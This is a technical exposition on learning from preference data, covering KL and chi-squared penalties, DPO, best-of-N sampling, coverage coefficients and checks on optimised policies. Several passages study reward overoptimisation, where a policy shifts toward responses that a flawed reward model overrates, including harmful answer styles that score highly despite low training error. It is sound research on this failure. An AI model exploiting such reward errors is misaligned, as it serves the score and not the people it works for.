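This choice of β depends on the comparator's coverage as well as γ, whereas the square-root penalty needs only γ. But the bound is not very sensitive to errors in β. If β is ten times too small or too large, the bound becomes about 6γ√C(π*). By comparison, a KL penalty that is ten times too weak can raise the limit on the density ratio from 2.7 to 22,000.

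The maximiser has the density ratio max{0, (f̂(x,a) − λ(x))/(2β)}, where λ(x) makes the probabilities sum to one. The ratio grows linearly with the score instead of exponentially, so its limit in the table is much lower.

For example, a prompt might have a good and a mediocre response that each make up almost half of the data, and a rare response with a probability of one in a million. Their true rewards are 0.6, 0.5 and 0. The only function in the reward class scores the first two correctly but gives the rare one a score of 1, so γ and ε₂ are both about 0.001. The good response has C = 2.

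| β | Regret with a KL penalty | Regret with a chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.027 | 0.038 |
| 0.05 | 0.015 | 0.025 |
| 0.02 | 0.60 | 0.000007 |
| 0.001 | 0.60 | 0.0001 |
| 0.00001 | 0.60 | 0.012 |

A β of about 0.05 is close to optimal for the KL penalty. If β is larger, the policy gives the mediocre response too often, and if it is much smaller, the policy switches to the rare response. A wide range of β values does better than the chi-squared guarantee of 2γ√C(π*), which is 0.003.

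As the approximation error shrinks, regret under the KL penalty falls much more slowly than the chi-squared guarantee. Suppose the rare response has probability p and the good response has a reward 0.4/log(1/(2p)) higher than the mediocre one. If β is at most this gap, the KL-penalised policy gives the rare response at least as often as the good one. If β is larger, it gives the mediocre response at least a third as often as the good one. Regret is therefore at least of order 1/log(1/ε₂) for every β, while the chi-squared guarantee is of order ε₂.

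Song and colleagues had conjectured that a KL penalty cannot give a meaningful guarantee when the data cover only the comparator. The example confirms this for an imperfect reward class. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2024 paper introducing chi-squared preference optimisation had already shown that KL-penalised policies can miss the single-policy rate whatever the value of β, and that policies trained with a chi-squared penalty can achieve it.

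The derivation above does not require the true reward r* to be in the reward class, because γ can include approximation error. A direct version of the method trains a policy without first fitting f̂, so its policy class determines the reward class. Wherever a policy π gives a response positive probability, the formula for the ratio implies a reward of 2β·π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x) + λ(x). The term γ then includes the distance from r* to these implied rewards. This distance is zero only if the policy class contains the optimal policy for r* under the penalty, which is different for each β.

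### Direct preference optimisation and unrecorded responses

Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO) in 2023, using the same idea with a KL penalty. Solving the formula for the KL-penalised policy for the reward gives

r(x,a) = β·log(π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)) + β·log Z(x).

The last term is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it cancels when two of them are compared. DPO inserts the first term, called the implicit reward, into the Bradley–Terry model and chooses the policy under which the recorded choices are most probable. The developer therefore doesn't need to fit a reward model and then improve the policy by repeatedly sampling from it.

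The implicit reward of a policy has no upper limit, so the bound e^(R/β) does not apply. Suppose the preference data compares only two responses, which are equally common and equally good, and a third response has probability zero under π_ref. One policy gives each of the first two responses half the time. Another gives each of them 0.5% of the time and the third 99% of the time. Both policies predict that either of the first two is equally likely to be preferred over the other, so they have the same DPO loss.

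Song and colleagues show that the problem remains even if the implicit reward, including its constant, closely matches r* on the recorded responses. If the implicit reward is too low by δ on every recorded response, the policy gives a share 1 − e^(−δ/β) of its probability to responses outside the record. With β = 0.1, this share is about 10% for an error of 0.01 and 39% for an error of 0.05. The policy's KL divergence is then infinite, so its penalised value is minus infinity.

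This result is less dramatic when measured in true reward, since moving 10% of the probability lowers the expected reward by at most 10% of the reward range. It also shows only that some policy with an accurate implicit reward is bad. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) notes that it is unclear whether DPO would produce such a policy.

Global coverage rules the problem out. Under this condition, Song and colleagues bound DPO's regret by a constant times C_glo times the root-mean-square error of the implicit reward. However, C_glo is at least one divided by the smallest probability of any response, so the bound is far too large to be useful for long texts.

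Hybrid preference optimisation aims to keep the policy closer to the reference policy by adding a KL penalty to the DPO loss, estimated from the current policy's own unlabelled responses. On a summarisation task with a model of 2.8 billion parameters, it reduced the divergence from the reference policy from 69 with DPO to 49, and raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 44.4% to 50.5%. A model half that size showed similar changes. These results are averages over only three training runs, but they are consistent with the theory that DPO's loss lets the policy drift too far from the reference policy.

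### When DPO's implicit rewards do not include the true one

DPO remains subject to approximation error even with unlimited data and a uniform data policy. Gopalan and colleagues prove that DPO selects among the implicit rewards of its policy class the same way maximum likelihood selects among functions in a reward class. DPO's result therefore depends on how often each pair of responses is compared in the data.

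In their main example, three responses have true rewards of 2, 3 and 1. The policy class has one parameter θ, and the probabilities of the responses are proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. The reference policy has θ = 0, so every implicit reward has the form (βθ, −βθ, 0), up to a constant. If almost all recorded pairs compare the first response with the third, DPO sets βθ close to 1 to match their difference in reward. This makes the first response more likely but the second, which is the best, less likely. The table shows the results for β = 1.

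| Policy | First response | Second response (best) | Third response | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.00 |
| DPO, mostly first–third pairs | 67% | 9% | 24% | 1.85 |
| DPO, all pairs equally common | 21% | 48% | 31% | 2.17 |
| Exact reward with a KL penalty, same policy class | 9% | 66% | 25% | 2.42 |

Gopalan and colleagues state the result for large β because their general argument uses a linear approximation. In this example the implicit rewards are exactly linear in θ, so DPO does worse than the reference policy at every β.

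They say the example has perfect coverage because the reference policy is uniform. This is true for single responses, since no density ratio exceeds 3. But the record contains almost no comparisons between the best response and any other, so its coverage of pairs is very poor. If the two responses in each pair were drawn independently from the reference policy, all pairs would be equally common, and DPO would improve on the reference.

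The last row assumes that the learner knows the true reward. With unlimited data, a reward model with a separate score for each response would learn it, even from data this lopsided. But if the reward model were also restricted to scores of the form (t, −t, 0), it would make the same mistake as DPO. Reward learning does better here because its reward class is richer, which using a separate reward model does not guarantee.

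Gopalan and colleagues' proposed remedy, AuxDPO, enlarges DPO's reward class in the same way. It adds auxiliary variables to the implicit reward, but only in directions that would not change the KL-penalised policy when β is large. In the example, these directions raise the first two rewards equally or change the third. With the auxiliary variables, the fit can match all three true rewards, and it then sets θ to −0.5/β, the right value for large β. Gopalan and colleagues report that AuxDPO consistently outperformed DPO at matching held-out human preferences.

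An earlier comparison favours DPO. Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, analyse linear rewards and log-linear policies, whose probabilities are proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of features. They assume that some linear reward is within ε∞ of r* everywhere. Apart from estimation error and the cost of the KL penalty, their regret bound is 2ε∞ for reward learning. For DPO it is the smaller of 2ε∞ and a multiple of

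β·KL(π_θ*‖π*_β),

where π*_β is the optimal policy under the KL penalty and π_θ* is the best log-linear one. They conclude that a developer can make DPO's approximation term vanish by setting β to order 1/√n, provided this divergence stays bounded.

The bound of 2ε∞ for reward learning has no coverage factor, which conflicts with the earlier results on linear rewards. In the earlier example, two recorded responses have features (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), and an unrecorded one has features (0, 1). Adding a recorded response with zero features and zero reward lets comparisons determine both weights. Maximum likelihood then fits every recorded comparison exactly, but it gives the unrecorded response a score of 0.60 instead of 0.38. With a small β and unlimited data, regret is close to 0.18, although 2ε∞ is 0.04. Nika and colleagues derive their bound from a theorem for realizable rewards, in which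 the fitted weights converge to the true ones. When the reward has a residual, the fitted weights can converge to other values, so the bound needs a term for the difference.

The result for DPO depends on whether the divergence stays bounded as β falls. For any policy π, β·KL(π‖π*_β) equals the regret of π under the penalised objective. If no policy in the class is close to optimal, this regret does not vanish as β falls, so the divergence grows like 1/β.

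In the summary example, a two-paragraph summary has a reward of 1 and summaries of other lengths have a reward of 0. Suppose the reference policy is uniform and every policy in the class gives each length a probability proportional to e^(θ·paragraphs). Even a learner that knew the true reward could do no better within this class than the reference policy, which has a value of 1/3. The reference policy's divergence from π*_β is 5.6 at β = 0.1 and 66 at β = 0.01, so β times the divergence rises from 0.56 to 0.66, close to its limit of 2/3.

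Nika and colleagues also assume that π*_β is log-linear, which would make the divergence zero and leave no approximation error to remove. They also limit the length of the policy's weight vector, so differences in implicit reward shrink in proportion to β, and a smaller β can increase DPO's approximation error. The result therefore does not establish that DPO handles an imperfect reward class better.

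### Best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N sampling draws N responses from π_ref and returns the one with the highest fitted score, leaving the language model unchanged. Huang and colleagues analyse it for a single prompt and a given reward model, whose root-mean-square error on π_ref's responses is ε_RM. Their results do not depend on where this error comes from, so ε_RM can include approximation error.

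Each of the N draws produces a given response y with probability π_ref(y), so best-of-N sampling returns y with probability at most N·π_ref(y). The ratio of these two probabilities is therefore at most N, as the first table shows. By the change of measure, the reward model overrates the returned response by at most √N·ε_RM on average.

A small N also has a cost, because the sample may contain nothing as good as the comparator's response. If the comparator always gives a response with probability 1/C, the sample misses it with probability (1 − 1/C)^N, or about e^(−N/C). A comparator that spreads its probability over many responses is harder to match, because some of these may have density ratios well above N. By Markov's inequality, the comparator gives such responses with probability at most C/N. For rewards between 0 and 1, Huang and colleagues prove that for large enough N

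regret ≲ C·log(1/ε_RM)/N + √N·ε_RM.

The table gives the rates for the best choice of N and for the pessimistic variant. C∞ is the comparator's largest density ratio. The last column leaves out constants and uses ε_RM = 0.01, C = 20 and C∞ = 10,000.

| Method | Setting | Regret | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-N, using C | N ≈ (C·log(1/ε_RM)/ε_RM)^(2/3) | (C·ε_RM²·log(1/ε_RM))^(1/3) | 0.21 |
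| Best-of-N, using C∞ | N ≈ C∞·log(1/ε_RM) | √(C∞·ε_RM²·log(1/ε_RM)) | 2.1 |
| Pessimistic variant | β ≈ ε_RM/√C, N at least about √C/ε_RM | √C·ε_RM | 0.045 |

No method can improve on the last rate by more than a constant factor. For any method and any C of at least 16 that some policy attains, Huang and colleagues construct a problem where the method's regret is at least ¼√C·ε_RM. They also show that best-of-N cannot match this rate in general, because even when C is of constant order, there are problems where its regret is of order ε_RM^(2/3) for every N, up to logarithmic factors. In those problems, reducing the reward error to a tenth reduces regret only to about a fifth.

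The weakness of best-of-N is that raising N makes a good response more likely to be available but also lets the policy move further from the data. In the example with the one-in-a-million response, N = 17 is ideal, with a regret of about 0.00001. That is far lower than any KL penalty achieves, and it fits the second row of the table because C and C∞ are both 2. Regret rises to 0.0006 with a thousand samples and to 0.38 with a million, when the rare response usually appears in the sample.

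The pessimistic variant separates the two roles by sampling approximately from the chi-squared-penalised policy. It draws N responses and uses their scores to estimate the constant λ in that policy's density ratio. It then goes through sampled responses one at a time, accepts each with a probability proportional to its estimated ratio, and returns the first it accepts. Since the ratio is at most of order 1/β, it needs only about 1/β samples. The same procedure with a KL penalty could need e^(1/β). Huang and colleagues bound its regret, up to constants, by

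√C·ε_RM + βC + ε_RM²/β,

which are the three terms of the chi-squared derivation. Once N is large enough for a given β, this guarantee holds however many more samples the developer draws. A good β still depends on C and ε_RM, which the developer may not know.

Huang and colleagues compare the two methods on mathematics and chemistry questions with four reward models. With Phi-3-Mini as the language model and 8,192 samples per question, the results depended mainly on the quality of the reward model. On the school-mathematics benchmark GSM8K, the weakest reward model made best-of-N 5.6% less accurate than the language model alone, while the pessimistic variant was 0.9% more accurate. With the two strongest reward models, best-of-N beat the pessimistic variant by 0.1 and 0.7 percentage points.

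Many of these differences are not statistically significant. The comparison also favours the pessimistic variant, because Huang and colleagues used its best β but did not tune N for best-of-N. They suggest that the methods perform similarly because answers are either right or wrong. The optimal policy can then choose uniformly among the correct answers, which makes C and C∞ equal. They expect larger gains on tasks with finer grading, such as judging whole proofs, but leave this to future work.

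Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, point out that theories of this kind usually take the reward model's accuracy as given. Their own theory includes learning the reward from data, but assumes the true reward is always 0 or 1 and belongs to the reward class.

By the earlier results, a Bradley–Terry fit with an imperfect class and unlimited data has a centred error of at most ½√S·ε₂, where S depends on the largest reward difference. This centred error can replace ε_RM because best-of-N and its pessimistic variant only compare responses to the same prompt. With a suitable β, the regret of the pessimistic variant, averaged over prompts, is then at most of order √(S·C)·ε₂.

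### Fast rates and approximation error

Several recent results show that learning can be much faster with a KL penalty. In most of the bounds so far, the estimation term shrinks as 1/√n, so a regret of ε takes on the order of 1/ε² records. Zhao, Ji and colleagues (2025) show in *Nearly Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits under Single-Policy Concentrability* that a pessimistic learner needs only about 1/ε. Wu and colleagues obtain the same rate without pessimism. Both papers assume that the function class contains the true function, and both measure regret under the penalised objective, E_π[r*] − β·KL(π‖π_ref).

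Neither paper covers an imperfect reward class, but a short calculation shows that a version of the fast rate survives. At each prompt, the penalised regret of π̂ is exactly

(1/(2β)) · Var_{π_t}(r* − f̂),

where π_t is the KL-penalised policy for some reward between f̂ and r*. This is the remainder term in a Taylor expansion of β·log Z, whose first derivative is an average reward and whose second derivative is a variance divided by β. The density ratio of π_t is also at most e^(R/β), so averaging over prompts gives

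penalised regret ≤ e^(R/β) · γ²/(2β).

For least squares, γ² is at most 2ε₂² plus a term of order log|F|/n, so the estimation term keeps its fast rate and the approximation error now appears squared in the bound. With R = 1 and γ = 0.05, the bound is 0.003 at β = 1 and 275 at β = 0.1, so it is useful only when the penalty is strong or the error is very small.

This does not contradict the lower bounds of order √C·ε₂, because they concern ordinary regret. Ordinary regret against a comparator π can exceed penalised regret by up to β·KL(π‖π_ref). Shrinking this gap requires reducing β, which makes the factor e^(R/β) grow exponentially.

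Zhao and colleagues avoid the exponential factor through pessimism. Their learner subtracts a penalty from each score so that, with high probability, the gap g = r* − f̂ is never negative. As the reward moves from f̂ towards r*, the policy shifts probability to responses with larger g, so the average of g² rises and is largest under π*_β. The KL-penalised regret is therefore at most E_{π*_β}[g²]/(2β), which depends on the coverage of π*_β alone.

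This argument fails when there is approximation error, because their penalty accounts only for estimation error and their coverage coefficient compares only functions inside the class. In the example with the one-in-a-million response, the class has a single function, so there is no estimation error and no reason for a penalty. At β = 0.02, π*_β has a density-ratio coefficient of about 2, and γ² is one in a million. Yet the learner still gives the rare response almost every time, and its penalised regret is 0.86 however much data it has.

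A larger penalty restores the single-policy result if some f° in F is within ε∞ of r* everywhere. Let D(x,a) be the most that two functions in F can differ at (x,a), relative to their root-mean-square difference on the record, and let ρ be an upper limit on the root-mean-square difference between the fit and f°. If the learner subtracts ρ·D(x,a), then f̂ is at most r* + ε∞. Lowering all scores by ε∞ would not change the policy, so the argument applies to g + ε∞, which is never negative and is at most 2ε∞ + 2ρD. This gives

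penalised regret ≤ (4/β) · (ε∞² + ρ² · E_{π*_β}[D²]).

For least squares, ρ² is of order ε∞² + log|F|/n, so the estimation term again shrinks as 1/n and only the optimal policy's coverage matters. As with the earlier pessimistic learners, the penalty must not shrink to zero as the data grow, and setting it requires an upper bound on ε∞.

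## Reward models trained on narrow preference data

Preference data are often narrow, and different kinds of narrowness affect different coverage coefficients. A developer may take all the prompts from one kind of user, sample all the responses from one language model, or show raters pairs of responses that differ mainly in length.

| What the data lack | Example | What grows |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Only chat questions, for a model that will also answer maths questions | The ratio between the prompt distributions, which C(π) leaves out |
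| Responses | Every response comes from one small model | C(π) |
| Variation in features | Paired responses differ only in length | Feature coverage and the density ratio for pairs |

C(π) compares how often π and π_ref give a response to the same prompt, then averages over the recorded prompts. If prompts have distribution ρ in the record and ρ′ in use, the change of measure needs the ratio for prompt and response together. Its mean square is

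E[(ρ′(x)/ρ(x)) · C_x(π)], where x follows ρ′

and C_x(π) is the coefficient at prompt x. Suppose maths questions make up 1% of the recorded prompts but half of the prompts in use, and C_x(π) is 2 everywhere. C(π) is then 2, but the joint coefficient is about 50. With no maths questions in the record it would be infinite, and C(π) would still be 2.

Collecting more responses to the same prompts does little about this. For regression on rating differences, Lee and colleagues prove a bound with one term that shrinks with the number of prompts and another that shrinks with the total number of ratings. If scores and ratings are at most 1 in absolute value and the rating noise has a standard deviation of 0.2, going from 2 to 1,000 ratings per prompt lowers the bound by 38%, while doubling the number of prompts halves it. A linear class does better because it uses the same weights at every prompt.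 If it can represent all reward differences exactly and there are enough prompts, the leading error term depends only on the total number of ratings.

Missing feature variation is harder to notice. Suppose the tone of the recorded responses varies from prompt to prompt, but the two responses to any one prompt always have the same tone. Training on these pairs leaves the weight on tone undetermined, as in the earlier example of short and long responses. This is harmless while the policy uses the tone recorded for each prompt, but if the policy changes the tone, its score depends on an arbitrary weight. C(π) may not reflect this problem if someone selected the pairs instead of drawing both responses independently from π_ref.

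A preference dataset can also lack bad responses. *Position: Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data* (2026) argues that reward models for robots need examples of failure. It tests three such models on videos of real robots failing, and all three assign rising rewards even during the failure. On simple tasks such as picking up an object, the models order 72–77% of pairs correctly, but their accuracy approaches that of random guessing as tasks become more complex. A dataset of only good behaviour may cover the comparator very well, but a greedy learner cannot learn from it that other behaviour is worse.

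### Coverage of whole texts

For language models, C(π) grows quickly with the length of the response. If each token is 1.05 times as likely under π as under π_ref, a response of 200 tokens is 1.05²⁰⁰ ≈ 17,000 times as likely. The square root of that is about 131, so on a reward scale from 0 to 1, an approximation error of 0.02 becomes 2.6 in the bound.

Policies in real experiments move much further than this. By Jensen's inequality, C(π) is at least e^KL, where KL is the policy's divergence from π_ref. Song and colleagues' hybrid method had a divergence of 49 on summaries, so its C(π) was above 10²¹. GPT-4 still chose its summaries about half the time.

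The bound is so loose because it assumes that the reward error falls exactly where the policy has moved. Let w be the density ratio and Δ the centred error of the fitted reward. Since Δ averages to zero on the record, E[w·Δ] is the covariance of w and Δ, and therefore

average error under π = corr(w, Δ) · γ · √(C(π) − 1).

The earlier inequality replaces the correlation with 1. In an invented example, each of a text's 200 tokens is either a formal or an informal word. The data policy picks each kind half the time, and the new policy picks the formal word 61.2% of the time. The mean squared ratio is 1.05 per token, so C(π) is again about 17,000. The table compares two reward models with the same root-mean-square error on the recorded data.

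| Error in the fitted reward | γ | Bound under the new policy | Actual average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each formal word adds 0.003 too much | 0.02 | 2.7 | 0.065 |
| Texts with 124 or more formal words score 1 too much | 0.02 | 2.7 | 0.44 |

In the first row, the error is spread evenly over the words, and the multiplier is about 3 instead of 131. In the second row, the overrated texts make up 0.04% of the record but 44% of the new policy's output. Even this error is far below the bound, because reaching it would require errors much larger than the reward scale on a few extremely rare texts.

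Optimisation makes the second pattern more likely. As the penalty weight β of the exact KL-penalised policy falls, the average true reward at each prompt rises at a rate of Var(r*) + Cov(r*, Δ) per unit increase in 1/β, and the average overrating rises at a rate of Var(Δ) + Cov(r*, Δ), with variances and covariances taken under the current policy. At the start, when the policy is still π_ref, the true reward rises 100 times as fast as the overrating if r* has a standard deviation of 0.2 and is uncorrelated with the error, and γ is 0.02. Mild optimisation can therefore work well even when the bound is useless.

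However, once the policy produces the overrated texts in the second row 44% of the time, the variance of the error is 0.25. If the true reward still has a standard deviation of 0.2 and is uncorrelated with the error, the overrating grows six times as fast as the true reward.

### Low training error and high regret

Lukas Fluri, in a summary of the paper on error-regret mismatch, explains how its definition of a safe data distribution works. The distribution is safe for an error level e and a regret level L if every reward model with a mean absolute error of at most e leads to an optimal policy with regret below L. For a single prompt and rewards between 0 and 1, the paper proves that it is enough to have

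e < p_min · L/√2,

where p_min is the probability of the rarest response. This condition is tight up to a factor of √2. If the rarest response has a probability of one in a thousand and the developer wants a regret below 0.1, the mean error has to be below 0.00007. With all possible texts as responses, p_min is so small that no realistic training run could meet the condition.

Collecting a different data set may not help. Suppose there are 100 distinct styles of harmful answer, such as replacing every space with a cat emoji. Whatever the data distribution, at least one style has a probability of 1% or less. A reward model can give that style the highest score, score everything else correctly, and still have a mean error of at most 0.01. Fluri and colleagues use this argument to show that if there are at least 1/e such styles, no data distribution is safe at error level e. They prove a related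 result for policies trained with a penalty such as KL, but it requires the bad responses to be even rarer.

These proofs show only that a bad reward model exists, and leave open whether training would find it. The analysis treats training as a black box, so it does not separate approximation error from estimation error. If the reward class contains r*, enough labelled examples of the rare style will rule out a model that overrates that style. If the class does not contain r*, the bad model may be the best fit no matter how many examples are added, as with straight-line scores for summaries.

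### Measured losses of accuracy

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, measure how well reward models rank responses unlike their training data. They train explicit and implicit reward models on the same comparisons. An explicit model computes a weighted sum of a language model's internal features, and an implicit one uses the log probability ratio from DPO. The comparisons come from either UltraFeedback, which covers general chat, or RewardMATH, which covers maths. The table gives the share of pairs ranked correctly, averaged over six language models with one to eight billion parameters and three runs of each.

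| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Chat, with responses reworded or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | Maths, same data set | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | Maths, another data set | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The second row tests missing responses. The prompts stay the same, but GPT-4.1 has paraphrased every response or translated it into French or Spanish. The explicit models lose about nine percentage points. In the last row both prompts and responses change, and models that were almost perfect on maths do no better than guessing.

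In a smaller experiment, Razin and colleagues train explicit and implicit reward models to prefer responses that agree with a statement to responses that disagree. Both types rank the original wordings perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models are still right every time, but the implicit ones are right only about 2% of the time. Both types are trained on the same data and tested on the same paraphrases, so their density ratios are identical and the difference in accuracy comes from how they generalise. Training changes an explicit score through the features of the whole response, which are similar for paraphrases, whereas an implicit score depends more on the particular tokens.

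Razin and colleagues do not separate approximation error from estimation error. In the table, however, explicit models trained on maths rank maths responses almost perfectly, so a reward class too small for maths probably does not explain the 62% accuracy of chat-trained models on maths and code. Missing data are a more likely cause. Confirming this would require training one model on both data sets and checking that it does well on both. Accuracy is also an incomplete measure, because it ignores the size of each error and a policy is sensitive to the largest ones.

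Changing the prompt while keeping the responses is also a hard test. *RMGAP* (2026) uses sets of four responses in different styles. For each response, a language model writes a prompt that calls for that style, and each prompt also appears in two paraphrased versions. A reward model has to score the response that fits the prompt higher than the others. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which Lee and colleagues used as one of their stand-ins for the true reward, ranks 70.0% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The benchmark only tests trained reward models, so it cannot show whether more data or a richer reward class would improve the result.

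### More data, a larger class or fresh responses

The order-of-magnitude bound √C·ε₂ + √(C·log|F|/n) gives a rough comparison of three remedies. The table starts from a small reward class with an approximation error of 0.02 and C = 100. The large class contains the true reward, so its approximation error is zero. In the last two rows, fresh responses lower C to 2.

| Reward class | log\|F\| | ε₂ | C | Bound at n = 100,000 | Bound at n = 10 million |
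|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 50 | 0.02 | 100 | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Large | 5,000 | 0 | 100 | 2.24 | 0.22 |
| Small | 50 | 0.02 | 2 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Large | 5,000 | 0 | 2 | 0.32 | 0.03 |

With 100,000 records, the large class has a much worse guarantee than the small one, even though it contains the true reward function. The guarantees are equal at about ten million records, and beyond that the large class has the better one. More data cannot lower the small class's bound below 0.20. Lowering C from 100 to 2 reduces both terms by a factor of seven, so 100,000 records with good coverage give a better guarantee than ten million with poor coverage.

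The table may overstate the benefit of fresh responses because it holds ε₂ fixed. In the summary example, when one summary in a thousand was long, the best straight line had an ε₂ of 0.063. If the developer adds long summaries until all three lengths are equally common, the coefficient for a long summary falls from 1,000 to 3, but ε₂ rises to 0.47. The line already fit long summaries badly, but they were too rare to add much to ε₂. Any line that slopes up or down still leads to a regret of 1, so this developer needs a richer class of reward models.

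If raters cannot judge new responses, choosing the recorded pairs carefully can still reduce the number of labels needed. *OPRIDE* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trains several reward and value functions and selects the pair of trajectories whose estimated difference in value varies most across these functions. The paper reports strong results on simulated robot tasks with as few as ten labelled pairs. However, the method chooses only among recorded trajectories, so it cannot add behaviour that the record lacks.

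### Sampling from the current policy

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) analyse a version of DPO that works in rounds in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*. In each round, the current policy generates pairs of responses, a labeller compares them, and DPO fits the next policy to the new labels. The policies are log-linear, with feature vectors of length at most 1. The coverage coefficient is the feature coverage of the target policy by the sampling policy, computed with variances instead of mean squares.

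If the sampling policy's weights are within a distance r of the target's, the coverage coefficient is at most e^(2r). This bound is about 22,000 for r = 5 and 7.4 for r = 1. A large enough first batch moves the policy closer to the target, where coverage is better, so the next batch of the same size is more informative. The distance to the target then shrinks by a constant factor each round until it reaches a limit that depends on the batch size but not on coverage.

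An offline learner is limited to its original coverage, C, so it needs on the order of C/e² comparisons to get within a distance e of the target weights. Learning in rounds needs on the order of the larger of R²/e² and C·log(R/e), where R is the largest possible distance at the start. For C = 10,000, R = 5 and e = 0.1, offline learning needs a million comparisons and learning in rounds needs about 39,000, ignoring constants and factors for the number of features. The first round still needs on the order of C comparisons because its data comes from the original policy.

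Kim and colleagues also show how to keep the number of comparisons from depending on C. They draw half of each batch from a fixed set of prompts and responses, designed so that no feature direction is poorly covered. Two rounds are then enough. The developer can construct the set before training, but must solve a design problem for every prompt.

The analysis covers only estimation error, since it assumes that the policy class contains the target. Kim and colleagues remark that an additive error term would extend it to other cases, but they don't work out how large the term would be. Judging by the summary example, the term could be as large as the whole reward range.

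A second theorem covers the case where a fixed reward model provides the labels and the policy learns from differences in that model's scores. Apart from constants, the final error is the largest of an estimation term, a term that shrinks with each round, and the reward model's error under the target policy, which never disappears. Sampling fresh responses improves the coverage of the policy's training data, but the reward model still has only its original data, and correcting it takes fresh labels from raters.

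The experiments also use reward models as labellers. On a general chat task with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the length-controlled win rate on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark was 32.0% before training and 41.3% after three passes of ordinary DPO over one set of responses. Three rounds with fresh responses raised it to 45.4%. On a summarisation task, repeated over five runs, DPO on fixed data stopped improving after the first pass, while DPO with fresh responses made large gains.

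These results fit the theory, but they do not isolate coverage as the cause. The policies trained in rounds received new labels in each round, so they also had more data. In the chat experiment, the advantage of fresh responses is less clear on other benchmarks. On TruthfulQA, for example, fresh responses gave a score of 55.5%, compared with 57.2% for ordinary DPO. Neither experiment separates approximation error from estimation error.

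### Checking the optimised policy

The most direct check is to have raters judge responses from the optimised policy π̂. Part of the policy's regret comes from the fitted reward overrating it, and the ratings can be used to estimate the average overrating without any coverage coefficient. If the gap between score and rating has a standard deviation of 0.3, 400 responses to different prompts give this average to within about 0.03. Raters would also have to judge 400 responses from π_ref to cancel a constant offset in the scores, and the margin would widen to about 0.04.

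Old ratings cannot replace new ones, even when weighted by density ratios. The weighting reduces the effective sample size from n ratings to n/C, where C is the coverage coefficient, so 100,000 old ratings are equivalent to about six new ones when C is 17,000.

The check gives no information about good responses that the reward model underrates, because π̂ rarely produces them. A sample of 400 responses has a 67% chance of missing a failure that occurs once in a thousand. If the sampled prompts are as narrow as the training prompts, the check also misses failures on other prompts. The result applies only to the policy that produced the sample. If a developer uses such samples to choose the best of 100 equally good policies, the winner's estimated value will be too high by about 2.5 standard errors, so the chosen policy needs to be checked on a new sample.

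Signals that take less work than labeling can show when to label again. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, recommends monitoring the KL divergence from the reference policy, held-out accuracy, calibration and examples with extreme rewards. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) adds disagreement between verifiers, and advises testing the policy with measures other than its own reward model. None of these signals is enough alone. In the example with formal words, the KL divergence is about 5 for both reward models, but one overrates the new policy by 0.065 and the other overrates it by 0.44.

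If the developer has responses from several language models, they can also leave one model's responses out of training and test the reward model on them. This measures the effect of changing the generator before any policy exists. It will probably understate the problem, because no one selected the left-out model for high scores under this reward model, whereas optimisation selects π̂ for high scores.

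Separating approximation error from estimation error takes more labels. A developer can retrain the reward model on a quarter, a half and all of the old data, and test each version on the labelled responses from π̂. If the error barely falls, more data of the same kind will not help much. The cause could be a function class that is too small or old data that contain no information about these responses. To tell which, the developer can add some of the new labels to the training data and test on the rest. If one function predicts both old and new responses well, the class was rich enough and the old data were too narrow. With 3,072 features, a few hundred new labels will usually be too few for this test, since the model can fit almost any 400 ratings exactly.
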